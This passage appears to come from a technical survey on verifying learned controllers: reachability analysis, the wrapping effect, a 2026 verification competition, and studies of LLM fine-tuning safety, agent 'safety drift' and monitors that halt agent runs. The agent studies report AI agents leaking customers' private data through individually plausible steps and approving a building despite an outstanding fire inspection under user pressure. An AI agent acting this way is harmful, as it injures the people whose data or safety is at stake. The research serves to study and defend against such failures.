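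The error comes from treating x and u as independent. The calculation allows a state of 0.25 with an output of +0.1, but the controller always pushes the other way. A method that keeps the formula u = −0.4x can combine the terms into 0.8x before adding the residual, and its range for x stays at ±0.25 indefinitely. Much of the difficulty in reachability analysis is preserving such relationships without making the computation too slow.

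### A capped residual as a disturbance

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, write the system as

ẋ = f(x, u, w)

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, u is the network's output and w is a disturbance. The analysis assumes only that w stays within a given set, and allows it to take any value in that set at any moment.

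A capped residual fits this description exactly. If the cap is α, the disturbance set contains every correction of size up to α, and step 3 of the cycle adds one of these to the network's output each time. One benchmark in a yearly competition for these tools has this form. In it, a simple car steers towards a target while its acceleration command includes an unknown error of up to 0.0001 (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

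If the enclosure does not intersect the unsafe set, the probability of harm is zero for every residual within the cap, whichever network produces it and even if an optimiser has searched for a harmful one. The developer can therefore retrain the residual without repeating the proof. A per-step limit is enough here because the computation already accounts for the horizon and the dynamics.

The proof has to cover the worst possible residual, though, including ones no training run would produce. If the proof fails, the developer can treat the trained residual as part of the controller and analyse that one network. The enclosure will usually be tighter, but the result holds only for those weights, so each update requires a new proof.

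Engineers can also choose the cap by repeating the analysis with different values of α. In the motor example, if runs start within 4.5 of zero, any cap up to 0.1 is safe. A loose enclosure would certify a smaller cap, or none.

The proof applies only to the modelled system and the chosen set of starting states, so it doesn't cover a real motor that is weaker than the equations assume. Tools also differ in how they model the controllers. The benchmark controllers update their output at fixed intervals, but one competition entrant, immrax, analyses them as if they updated continuously. The proof also ends at the horizon, unless a later enclosure fits inside an earlier one. In that case the system stays within the enclosures computed between those two points, which together form an invariant set.

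### Bounding the network's outputs

The fastest way to carry out step 2 is to pass lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer, but this loses the link between x and u, as in the motor example. CROWN, a widely used method, keeps part of that link by drawing straight lines above and below each neuron's response. A ReLU neuron outputs its input z when z is positive and zero otherwise, so for z between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2. Combining such lines across layers gives two linear functions of the state that bound the network's output from below and above. The gap between them shrinks as the box gets smaller.

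Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan use these lines to track the edges of the box directly. They build a system with two variables for each original state variable, one for its lower edge and one for its upper edge. Each edge moves outwards as fast as the dynamics, the network's bounds and the disturbance allow anywhere on that side of the box. One simulation of this doubled system encloses every run of the original, so the method is fast enough to repeat many times on smaller boxes.

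Huang and colleagues approximate the network with a Bernstein polynomial, which blends the network's outputs at a grid of points. With one input x between 0 and 1 and a polynomial of degree d, it is

B(x) = Σ_k f(k/d) · C(d, k) · x^k · (1 − x)^(d−k)

where k runs from 0 to d, f is the network and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. Take the ReLU neuron again and rescale its inputs to this range. The degree-2 polynomial needs only the outputs at −1, 0 and 1, which are 0, 0 and 1. In the original units it equals ((x + 1)/2)², and it is never more than 0.25 away from the true output.

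A proof needs a guaranteed limit on that error. Huang and colleagues can calculate one in advance from the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to a change in input. They usually get a tighter limit by measuring the error at sample points and using Lipschitz constants to limit how much the error can change between them. Their method works for networks that mix several kinds of neuron. It was about as accurate as two earlier tools, or more accurate, but it was slower. The grid grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 12 variables and degree 2 in each variable, it has 3^12, or about 531,000, points.

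Huang and colleagues use Taylor models to carry the result through the equations of motion. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains all the remaining error. The polynomial describes how the current state depends on where the run started, so the state and the controller's output stay linked, and the enclosure can have curved sides.

Polytopes, whose flat sides can face any direction, are another option. In *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2022) separate two sources of error. Shape-mismatch error occurs when the polytope's sides face the wrong way for the true set, and propagation error comes from loose bounds on the network. They reduce the mismatch by choosing new directions at each step from the network's weights. They also compute each enclosure directly from the starting box instead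 of from the previous enclosure. For step 10, they treat all ten steps as one deep network and bound its output. This prevents errors from passing from one enclosure to the next, but the network gets deeper with every step.

### The wrapping effect

A method that computes each step exactly can still greatly overestimate the reachable set if it encloses the result in a new box after every step. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45° at each step, and the starting states fill a square with sides parallel to the axes. After one step, the square stands on a corner, and the smallest box around it with sides parallel to the axes is √2 times as wide as the original square. Rump and Kashiwagi give this as the simplest example of the wrapping effect in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*.

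The next step rotates the whole box, including corners that no run can reach, and the new box drawn around it is again √2 times as wide. After 20 steps the computed box is 1,024 times as wide as the starting square, although the true set has made two and a half turns and exactly fills the original square.

Shorter steps make this worse. Neumaier (2002) calculates in *Taylor forms* that rotating by an angle α widens the box by a factor of cos α + sin α. A full turn therefore widens it by a factor of 16 in eight steps of 45°, but by a factor of about 480 in 360 steps of 1°.

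For any linear system x(t+1) = Ax(t), the true long-run growth per step is the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. But the width of the computed box grows with the spectral radius of |A|, which is A with each entry replaced by its absolute value. This happens because the computation adds widths even where the underlying uncertainties would cancel.

Revol (2023), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, gives a striking example from signal processing. A filter calculates each new value from the two before it and from recent inputs u:

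x(n) = 1.8x(n−1) − 0.9x(n−2) + 0.047(u(n) + u(n−1) + u(n−2))

The spectral radius is 0.949, so the effect of the starting values fades by about 5% per step. With inputs between 9.95 and 10.05, the output settles near 14. Successive values rise and fall together, so much of the uncertainty in 1.8x(n−1) cancels against that in 0.9x(n−2). Interval arithmetic adds the two widths instead, which raises the spectral radius to 2.208. The computed range is 0.1 wide at step 1, 117 at step 10 and about 10^33 at step 100, although the filter's actual values at that step span less than 0.6.

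The input range here serves the same role as a capped residual. An engineer who saw only the enclosure might conclude that tiny corrections make the filter diverge.

Sometimes a growing enclosure does reflect real growth. Neumaier also analyses a system near an unstable balance point, where small errors really double at each step but the computed error grows tenfold. The table compares all three systems using their long-run growth rates:

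| System | True growth per step | Computed growth per step | True factor after 20 steps | Computed factor after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 45° | 1 | 1.414 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Revol's filter | 0.949 | 2.208 | 0.35 | 7.6 million |
| Neumaier's unstable system | 2 | 10 | 1 million | 10^20 |

The enclosure grows exponentially in every row, so an engineer can't tell from the growth alone whether the system amplifies errors. Nedialkov and Jackson's *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods* treats wrapping as instability in the computation, which can occur whether or not the system is stable.

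The matrix measure from the discussion of contraction also uses absolute values, so for a linear system it predicts how boxes grow. When it is negative, the boxes shrink too. The system might still be stable when the measure is positive, and a different kind of enclosure might show that.

### Keeping the enclosure tight

One remedy is to rotate the box with the system. The tool stores the rotated axes and the box's limits along them. For the rotating square, this removes the growth. The tool must still enclose a residual in the new axes at every step, but in this case the extra widths add up instead of multiplying. Lohner's QR method, the standard version, recalculates the axes at every step, so the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of state variables instead of the square.

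For a linear system, a tool can also combine several steps before enclosing the result in a box. In Revol's filter, combining ten steps is enough for much of the cancellation to happen inside the formula. The spectral radius of |A^10| is about 0.78, so a computation that boxes only every tenth state converges. The box's width settles at about 1.2, roughly twice the true width. Revol points out that this approach does not carry over to other problems, though Entesari and Fazlyab's method of bounding many steps as one network has a similar purpose.

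Affine arithmetic is more general and writes each variable as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. If two variables depend on the same unknown, their uncertainties can cancel, so subtracting a variable from itself gives exactly zero. The resulting shapes are zonotopes, polytopes that are symmetric about their centres, and a linear step maps one zonotope exactly onto another. But each component of a new disturbance adds an unknown, so a residual with two components adds 2,000 over 1,000 steps. A tool that merges some of them to save time brings back part of the wrapping effect.

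Affine arithmetic can also do worse than plain intervals on a single operation. If x lies between 1 and 3, its square lies between 1 and 9, but ordinary affine arithmetic gives −1 to 9. Calculating 1/x² then fails because that range includes zero. Rump and Kashiwagi fix this by carrying a plain interval alongside each affine expression and using whichever limits are tighter.

Revol compared these methods on stable linear systems whose plain boxes diverge. The times below are for systems with well-scaled, well-conditioned matrices:

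| Method | Time with 10 variables | Time with 100 variables | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain boxes | 0.009 s | 0.016 s | Diverges |
| Lohner's rotated boxes | 0.017 s | 0.061 s | Diverges |
| Boxing every k-th step | 0.004 s | 0.005 s | Converges |
| Affine arithmetic | 8.2 s | 70.9 s | Converges with 10, diverges with 100 |

Rotated boxes still diverged because changing the axes adds its own overestimates. With 100 variables, affine arithmetic took over 4,000 times as long as plain boxes and only delayed the divergence.

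Taylor models help most with nonlinear systems, because their curved enclosures can follow a set that bends. In the early 2000s, researchers used them to enclose an asteroid's path over ten years. On a simpler orbit, a method based on rotated boxes enclosed the path for about three revolutions. Taylor models overestimated about a thousandth as much per revolution, but took about 60 times as much computing time. Neumaier rejects the claim that Taylor models practically eliminate wrapping. A Taylor model's error interval is itself a box, and even rounding errors inside it can grow exponentially. The asteroid calculation needed a further technique, which repeatedly absorbs the error interval into the polynomial. Neumaier expects this technique to work poorly when a system stretches sets in some directions and shrinks them in others.

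Another approach is to split the starting set into smaller boxes, enclose the runs from each box, and take the union. This works well when most of the error comes from loose bounds on the network or on nonlinear dynamics, since both tighten in small boxes. It works poorly for pure rotation. Cutting the square into 1,024 slices in each direction gives about a million boxes, and after 20 steps their union is still twice as wide as the true set. Splitting also doesn't reduce the width that a residual adds in a linear system, because the full range of residuals applies to every box.

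Harapanahalli and colleagues reduce the computation by splitting boxes only where and when they are growing fast. Their algorithm follows each box part of the way through a control step, measures how quickly it is widening and predicts its width at the end. If the prediction exceeds a chosen limit, the algorithm goes back and splits the box. It can reuse the larger box's bounds on the network for the smaller boxes, which avoids much of the work. On one benchmark, this gave 33% better accuracy than leading splitting methods in a quarter of the time.

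### Covering a controller that is hard to enclose

Some controllers solve an optimisation problem at every moment, which makes their outputs hard to bound over a set of states. A common example is a safety filter, which makes the smallest change to a command that keeps the system within safe limits. Such a filter can still leave a robot stuck short of its goal or let some state variables grow without limit, so engineers want to know which states the system can reach.

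Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, train a network to imitate the filter and compute a box that contains the network's runs. They then widen the box on all sides by a bound on the distance between the network's runs and the filter's. The widened box contains every run of the filter, although the tool analyses only the network.

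Grönwall's inequality shows how large such a margin might be. Suppose the difference between the two controllers pushes their runs apart at no more than 0.01 per second. The margin never exceeds 0.01 if the closed loop contracts at a rate of 1 per second, but it reaches about 1.5 after five seconds if the loop expands at that rate.

An engineer could treat a capped residual in the same way. They could compute the reachable set for the reference policy alone, then widen it by the largest deviation the residual can cause. This takes less computation than a new analysis with a disturbance set, and it gives a usable answer for any cap. But it replaces the detailed dynamics with a single growth rate, which can be far too pessimistic, as the motor example showed.

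### The 2026 competition

Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a neural cruise controller drives a car that follows another at about 30 metres per second. For five seconds after the car in front suddenly slows down, the controller must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance its own car travels in 1.4 seconds. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved in 3.2 seconds that the controller keeps this gap from every state in the starting set.

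Across 23 versions of the benchmarks, CORA proved that the controller met its requirement in 14, confirmed a violation in seven and reached no conclusion in two. Most answers took less than ten seconds. A quadrotor with 12 state variables took 33 seconds. For a cart that balances a pole, CORA took 227 seconds and succeeded only after the starting range of each of the four variables was shrunk to 40% of its original size, which left less than 3% of the original starting set.

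How a developer trains the controller can matter more than the choice of enclosure. In one task, a robot must drive around an obstacle, and the organisers supplied two networks of the same size, one trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Training on sets favours networks that respond similarly to similar states. CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds but needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard one.

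These systems are small and their tasks are short. The quadrotor's network has 192 hidden neurons, and the longest task lasts 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that current methods can't yet handle the very large networks used in many real applications. The vision-language-action models discussed earlier, in connection with residuals, are far larger, and step 2 would require bounding their outputs over every camera image the robot might see. For such robots, a proof of this kind is currently realistic only for smaller, lower-level controllers, such as the one that tracks target positions.

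### Finding out whether the growth is real

An enclosure gives an upper bound on how far the system can go, and a simulated run gives a lower bound, since every state it reaches belongs to the reachable set. If the two bounds are close, the enclosure is accurate and any growth in it reflects growth in the reachable set. If simulations stay close together while the enclosure spreads, the enclosure may be too loose, or the simulations may have missed the worst cases.

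Random simulations can easily miss extreme states. When Revol simulated the filter with random inputs, the values recorded between steps 100 and 500 lay between 14.08 and 14.15. But switching between 9.95 and 10.05, two inputs from the same range, about every ten steps, in time with the filter's natural oscillation, moves the output between about 13.8 and 14.4. These extremes are nearly ten standard deviations from the average under random inputs, so even billions of random runs would be very unlikely to reach them.

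Because the filter is linear, an engineer can calculate that this is the worst possible input sequence. The true range is therefore about nine times as wide as the recorded range. Almost all of the computed width of 10^33 comes from wrapping. In Neumaier's unstable system, by contrast, the distance between two simulated runs that start slightly apart would soon double at each step. That would prove real amplification, although much less than the enclosure implies.

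For most neural controllers nobody can calculate the worst case, so engineers search for it. They look for a starting state and a sequence of residuals within the cap that bring the system as close as possible to the unsafe set. To do this, they can follow gradients through a simulator or train a second policy as an adversary. Kim and colleagues' test with a worst-case residual was a simple version of this search.

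The competition's aircraft benchmark shows how much the choice of disturbance can matter. A neural system advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. In one version, the pilot's aircraft starts with a vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second. CORA proved that it avoids a near-collision if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a near-collision if the pilot always picks the one that brings the two aircraft closer together.

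Simulations have rounding errors too, so a violation by a tiny margin might not be real. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the requirement, CORA encloses that run using reachability analysis, which proves that the violation occurs in the model. The enclosure is much narrower for a single starting point than for a whole set, so wrapping enlarges it far less. CORA confirmed all seven of its negative results this way, rather than inferring them from an enclosure that overlapped the unsafe set.

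Some methods compute both bounds together. Entesari and Fazlyab repeatedly split the starting box and calculate lower and upper limits on how far the state can go in a given direction from each piece. They discard pieces that can't lead to the furthest state and split the rest until the limits are within a chosen tolerance. If the unsafe set lies beyond the upper limit, the system is safe. If it begins before the lower limit, at least one run crosses into it. Otherwise the engineer has to keep splitting, and the gap between the limits shows the remaining uncertainty.

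One of CORA's two inconclusive results was for a spacecraft approaching another to dock. Its simulated runs looked stable, but "the reachable set explodes over time". The permitted speed rises with distance, and at one corner of the starting set the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second when the limit is 0.403, so overestimating its speed by 2% there would make the proof fail. CORA found no evidence that the controller is unsafe, but it did not rule out a violation. An engineer could then try a tighter method, a smaller starting set or a stronger search for violations. If the controller includes a residual, they could also lower its cap until the proof succeeds, although wrapping can make the proof fail even with a cap of zero.

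## Evidence from fine-tuned language models and agents

Reachability analysis can't yet handle the language models used as agents, so researchers have to train these models and observe what they do. In 2026, several groups tested how well safe behaviour survives further training, and others recorded agents whose steps each looked reasonable but ended in harm.

### A small divergence in the wrong format

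In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small open model, safer. Its developers built it by training Qwen2.5-3B to write out its reasoning before answering. VibeThinker-3B gave unsafe responses to 15.4% of harmful requests, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B.

One of their training methods was GRPO with a KL penalty measured from the original VibeThinker. Every training conversation began with a safety prompt that told the model to decide whether the request was safe and to refuse if it wasn't. They then tested the model without this prompt, because people who download an open model may not include one.

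The measured divergence stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, but only in conversations that began with the safety prompt. In principle, a model could have zero divergence in training by matching the original exactly when the prompt is present, yet behave completely differently without it. The residual of 1.1x in the earlier imitation example had the same weakness, since it was zero in every state the reference visited.

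Real training is unlikely to split the two formats so cleanly, because the model uses the same weights for both. But the penalty allows large changes to the weights if they barely affect responses to the training prompts, and the effect of those changes on ordinary chat is unknown until someone measures it.

To get a guarantee for ordinary chat, a developer would have to measure the divergence on ordinary chat and apply Pinsker's inequality. Even 0.0019 nats per token would be too large for a useful guarantee, because responses averaged roughly 750 to 790 tokens. The total could therefore reach 1.5 nats, which allows the unsafe rate to change by up to 87 percentage points. The logged divergence is also only a rough estimate, because Latif and colleagues sampled responses with settings that favour likely tokens but calculated the divergence without those settings.

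They tested each model on 200 harmful requests, with eight responses to each and no safety prompt:

| Model | Unsafe responses | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 15.2% | −0.2 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Evolution strategies | 13.8% | −1.7 (−3.9 to +0.4) |
| ESPG | 9.9% | −5.5 (−7.6 to −3.5) |

The model trained with the KL penalty was about as unsafe as before. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty does not guarantee safety, but it does not show that a small divergence caused harm.

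Latif and colleagues propose ESPG, a method that uses evolution strategies. At each step, it makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores their responses, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. It also pulls the weights 0.5% of the way back towards their original values at each step. Without this pull, the method reached only 13.8%.

A limit on the weights applies regardless of the prompt, which may be why it helped in ordinary chat. But it guarantees a particular unsafe rate only if the developer knows how sensitive that rate is to the weights, and nobody estimated that sensitivity. The comparison with GRPO is weak because GRPO used 1,000 training prompts and ESPG used 30. Each method had only one training run, and the same language model scored the responses in both training and testing.

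The format can affect how often a model gives unsafe answers even when its weights stay the same. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of four sizes and found that turning on "thinking" mode raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the smallest increase could be due to chance. Rewording the requests had a much larger effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of harmful requests in their original form and 91.5% under the most effective of 20 rewordings.

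A KL limit can't detect either effect because it compares two policies in the same context, and here the policy stays the same while the context changes. The reference policy's probability of harm, h_ref, therefore has to come from tests in the formats people will use.

### Safety training that lasted

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that safe behaviour can be quite durable. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent uses simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to carry out dangerously. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't specify the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose instead.

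Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO teaches a model to prefer the better of two recorded runs and penalizes it for moving away from a reference model. Some models were trained only for safety, some only for helpfulness, and some for safety and then helpfulness. Other language models scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

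Persistence measures how much of the safety gain was left after the helpfulness training:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

If the scores were 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone and 2.34 after both, persistence would be 84%, which was the average across the four models. Individual results ranged from 64% to 105%. But when safety training came second, the models kept on average about a tenth or less of their helpfulness gains.

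During the helpfulness training, the reference was the safety-trained model. Plaut argues that the penalty for deviating from the reference still doesn't explain why safety lasted, because the same penalty had allowed a much larger change during the safety training. Halving the penalty also left average persistence at 84%.

However, equal penalties don't produce equal divergences, because divergence also depends on how strongly the training data push the model. The comparison uses safety scores, which don't measure how far each stage moved the policy. The helpfulness training might have kept the policy close to the safe model, or moved it far away in ways that didn't affect safety. Only the first would be evidence for limiting divergence. Plaut also couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

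The choice of reference policy mattered. Before Plaut's training, one evaluator scored the four models between 1.39 and 1.74 out of 3 for safety, compared with 2.62 for GPT-5. A tight limit on divergence from any of these original models would have preserved most of their unsafe behaviour.

The study covers one benchmark and one training method, applied through LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Plaut contrasts the result with earlier work on chat models, which generally found that further training made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Both findings can be true, because asking for a missing dose may also help the user, whereas refusing a request usually doesn't.

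### Training a model to have safe neighbours

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, prepare a model for later fine-tuning before it happens. Ordinary training maximises the model's own average reward. Their method, FRPO, aims for the policy π whose worst neighbour does best:

maximise over π the minimum over Q of E_Q[r], with average KL(Q ‖ π) ≤ ρ

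Here Q is any policy that later training might produce and ρ is the size of the neighbourhood. The worst Q multiplies the probability of each response by exp(−r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the mirror image of what a KL-penalised optimiser does to reach high rewards. The number λ depends on ρ, but in practice they choose it directly and maximise

−λ ln E_π[exp(−r/λ)]

together with the usual KL penalty. Suppose one model always scores 0.8 for safety, while another scores 1 on 90% of responses and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.9. But with λ at 0.2, the formula gives the first model 0.8 and the second only 0.45, because a small shift in the second model's probabilities could make its bad responses common.

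Sabbaghi and colleagues safety-trained two models of about seven billion parameters with either FRPO or ordinary GRPO, then fine-tuned them on general instructions or school mathematics. Safety fell as the models moved away from their starting points, but more slowly with FRPO than with GRPO. The FRPO models learned the mathematics about as well as the GRPO models, so they hadn't stayed safer just by learning less.

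In a separate test, a model trained on mathematics was fine-tuned to write code. Its mathematics score fell from 73.0% to 42.3% after ordinary training, but only to 64.5% with the best setting of FRPO. Evidently, two models can diverge from the reference policy by similar amounts and lose very different amounts of an earlier ability.

FRPO limits the average divergence over prompts, so its neighbourhood includes policies with a large divergence on a few prompts. Sabbaghi and colleagues allow this deliberately, because fine-tuning has to change some responses a lot.

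The units also don't match, because ρ in the theory is the divergence over a complete response, but λ was set using divergences per token. These mostly fell between 0.02 and 0.3 nats in the fine-tuning runs, which is 2 to 30 nats in total for a 100-token response. Policies within 30 nats of the starting model include some that almost always produce a response it would give once in a trillion tries. The good results therefore show that ordinary fine-tuning didn't find the worst policies within that distance, but they don't guarantee that none exist. The safety tests also used only single responses, so they don't cover agents that act over many steps.

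### Acceptable steps with an unsafe result

Suppose an agent has to summarise customer feedback for a team. It searches a database, reads some customers' emails, saves its notes and sends the team a summary that includes the customers' private details. Each step might pass a safety check, but together the steps leak data.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, call this pattern safety drift, which they define as every action being safe given its immediate context while the complete run violates a safety rule.

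One study recorded 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, with an average of about eight steps per run. For each step, the study tracked the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful kind of tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. A run counted as a violation if the agent had read sensitive data and then did something irreversible over a network, such as sending an email.

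| Type of task | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80% |
| System administration | 90 | 4% |
| Fixing code | 67 | 3% |

These rates may be too high. The labels depend mainly on which tools the agent used, so an email sent after reading a confidential file counts as a leak even if the email contains nothing confidential. Communication tasks usually require an email, which probably explains part of the 100% rate.

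Not every violation fits the definition of safety drift. Dhodapkar and Pishori used another language model to evaluate each action without the earlier ones as context. It flagged at least one action in 52.6% of the violating runs in their test set, but also in 38.2% of the other runs, so flags on single actions only weakly distinguished violating runs from the others.

They then estimated how likely an agent was to move from one level of risk to another at each step. In communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85.1% chance of a violation within five steps. In technical tasks, the chance was below 5% from any level. Their model also implies that every unsupervised agent will eventually commit a violation, because risk in the model can never fall and there is no state for finishing the task, whereas real agents usually finish and stop.

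A monitor based on these estimates caught 94.7% of violations in the test set and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the other runs. However, the monitor receives the task type as an input. Flagging every communication and data-handling run, without examining any steps, would catch 97% of violations in the full data and wrongly flag 12% of the other runs. Violation rates differ so much between task types that these results are weak evidence of how risk builds up within a run.

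### Giving agents more turns

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, tested 12 models as agents in 1,072 simulated scenarios. A second language model played a user who pressed the agent to finish the task, and a third judged the complete run. In one scenario, a building has passed all its inspections according to a summary, but a fire inspection is still outstanding in the original records. The agent checked the records, reported no problem and approved the building.

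On average, 47.1% of runs were unsafe, with rates ranging from under 10% for two Claude models to over 80% for Llama-3.3-70B. The rate was 71.5% for "long-horizon instability", a category in which agents skip checks or let earlier errors build up over several steps. Human reviewers agreed with the main judge on 78% of a sample of runs, about as often as they agreed with each other.

Runs in the main experiment were limited to four turns, which is short for a test of long tasks. Jia and colleagues therefore repeated 180 of the scenarios with a limit of ten turns. The unsafe rate for long-horizon instability was 62.9% with the four-turn limit and 80.0% with the ten-turn limit.

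This is weaker evidence of accumulation than it seems, because more turns mean more chances to fail even if the risk at each turn stays the same. If every run used all its turns and every turn carried the same risk, a failure rate of 62.9% after four turns would become about 92% after ten. The observed rise was smaller, although some runs end early and some scenarios are harder than others. The 180 scenarios also cover 16 categories, about 11 each, so the rates for single categories are imprecise.

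Each extra turn also brought another message from the user pushing the agent to continue, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a longer task from the effect of more pressure. Jia and colleagues closely examined 14 unsafe runs in this category, and in eight of them the failure began early instead of building up slowly, with the first unsafe behaviour occurring by the second turn.

Recognising a dangerous run while it is still in progress is difficult as well. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 language models watch 1,139 synthetic agent runs and decide when to stop them. In 40.7% of runs, the best model, GPT-4o, stopped the agent after the first warning sign but before the irreversible action and named the right type of risk. The models rarely stopped a run too late, but on average they stopped 47% of runs before there was any sign of danger.

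Sun and colleagues also replaced alarming words in the runs with neutral ones. The open models then lost most of their ability to intervene in time, while the leading closed models did better. Whether a step looks safe can therefore depend on its wording and on which model judges it.

### Looking safe and staying close

These three agent studies assess whether steps or runs look safe, not how far each step diverges from a reference policy.

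Suppose a reference agent asks for confirmation before sending a report 99.9% of the time, while a new agent sends it immediately 90% of the time. Sending a report looks routine, but the divergence at that step is 5.9 nats. Deleting old files without asking looks dangerous, yet if the reference does it 30% of the time and the new agent does it 31% of the time, the divergence is only 0.0002 nats.

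The runs that Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded all came from the same released model. If a developer chose that model as the reference, the divergence would be zero at every step, yet 52% of the runs ended in a labelled violation. The reference itself produced this harm, so no limit on deviation from it could have reduced the harm. The data illustrate how acceptable steps can combine into harm, but they don't test whether small deviations from a safe policy do the same.

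The fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, measured or limited divergence only in short interactions. Sabbaghi and colleagues measured both divergence and safety for single responses. Cohen and colleagues' Mixtral experiment held the total divergence to a fixed budget in short conversations without tools.

### A direct test

A direct test would start with an agent that rarely causes harm, say in 1% of runs, on tasks that researchers can lengthen from 10 steps to 250 by adding routine work, not extra pressure from the user. They would also run the reference agent at both lengths, because its own rate of harm might rise on the longer tasks.

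The researchers would then train new agents on a flawed reward, under one of two limits. The step-limited agents could diverge from the reference by at most 0.001 nats at any step, where a step is a complete action with all its tokens. The run-limited agents could diverge by at most 0.01 nats over the whole run, which is an average of 0.00004 nats per step on the longer tasks. Because token-level trust regions don't strictly enforce such limits, the researchers could enforce them while the agent runs, by blending in the reference's probabilities whenever a step would exceed its allowance.

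If the reference causes harm in 1% of runs at both lengths, the two-outcome inequality gives these upper limits:

| Agent | Highest rate of harm, 10 steps | Highest rate of harm, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Step-limited | 2.7% | 14% |
| Run-limited | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The experiment would measure how close real training comes to these limits. If harm under the step limit stayed near 1% even at 250 steps, per-step limits would be safer in practice than the worst case suggests. If harm rose with length under the step limit but not under the run limit, that would be strong evidence that small deviations add up. The researchers would need about 770 runs of each agent at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%.

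The researchers should also include agents with random deviations of the same size, to separate the effect of optimisation from the effect of many small deviations. To decide whether harm occurred, they should examine the final state of the files and the contents of any messages sent, since they can mislabel a harmless email if they look only at tool names. A separate judge who doesn't know the outcome could rate how safe each step looks, and the researchers could compare those ratings with how far each step diverges from the reference policy.

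Finally, researchers could replay each harmful run and return control to the reference policy at different steps. If the reference policy usually avoids the harm when it takes over before step 100 but almost never afterwards, the action at step 100 was probably decisive. If its chance of avoiding the harm falls gradually over many steps, the deviations accumulated.

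## Limits on states and whole runs

Replaying a harmful run can show when the reference policy could no longer have prevented the harm. If engineers can calculate that point in advance, they can keep the system from passing it, no matter how far its actions depart from the reference. Divergence budgets, cumulative prefix budgets and occupancy limits all cover more than a single step, but they still measure distance from a reference policy. The methods in this section restrict harm more directly by limiting the states a system may enter or the cost it may incur.

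### Stopping before a wall

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, illustrates the idea with a robot driving straight at a wall. Suppose the robot can speed up or slow down by at most 2 m/s every second. At speed v it needs v²/4 metres to stop, so its spare distance is

h = distance to the wall − v²/4

If h is negative, the robot may not have touched the wall yet, but no action can prevent the collision. The states where h is zero or more form an invariant set if the robot brakes fully whenever h reaches zero. Engineers call such a set controlled invariant, because from every state in it some available action keeps the system inside.

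Here h is also a control barrier function. Like the robot's barrier described earlier, it may fall no faster than α times its current value, and some available action must always achieve this. It can therefore fall quickly when the robot has plenty of room, but not at all once the room has run out. Driving at speed v uses up distance at a rate of v, and accelerating at a rate of a lengthens the stopping distance at a rate of va/2. The condition becomes

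a ≤ 2(αh/v − 1)

With α at 1 per second, the permitted action depends on both distance and speed:

| Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Spare distance h (m) | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 9 | Anything, including full acceleration |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Coast or brake |
| 2 | 1 | 1.75 | Accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s² |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Brake at 1 m/s² or more |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Brake at the full 2 m/s² |
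| 0.9 | 2 | −0.1 | Nothing prevents a collision |

A safety filter enforces this condition on each proposed action. If the equations are right, the robot never hits the wall, whatever policy proposes the actions and however long the run lasts.

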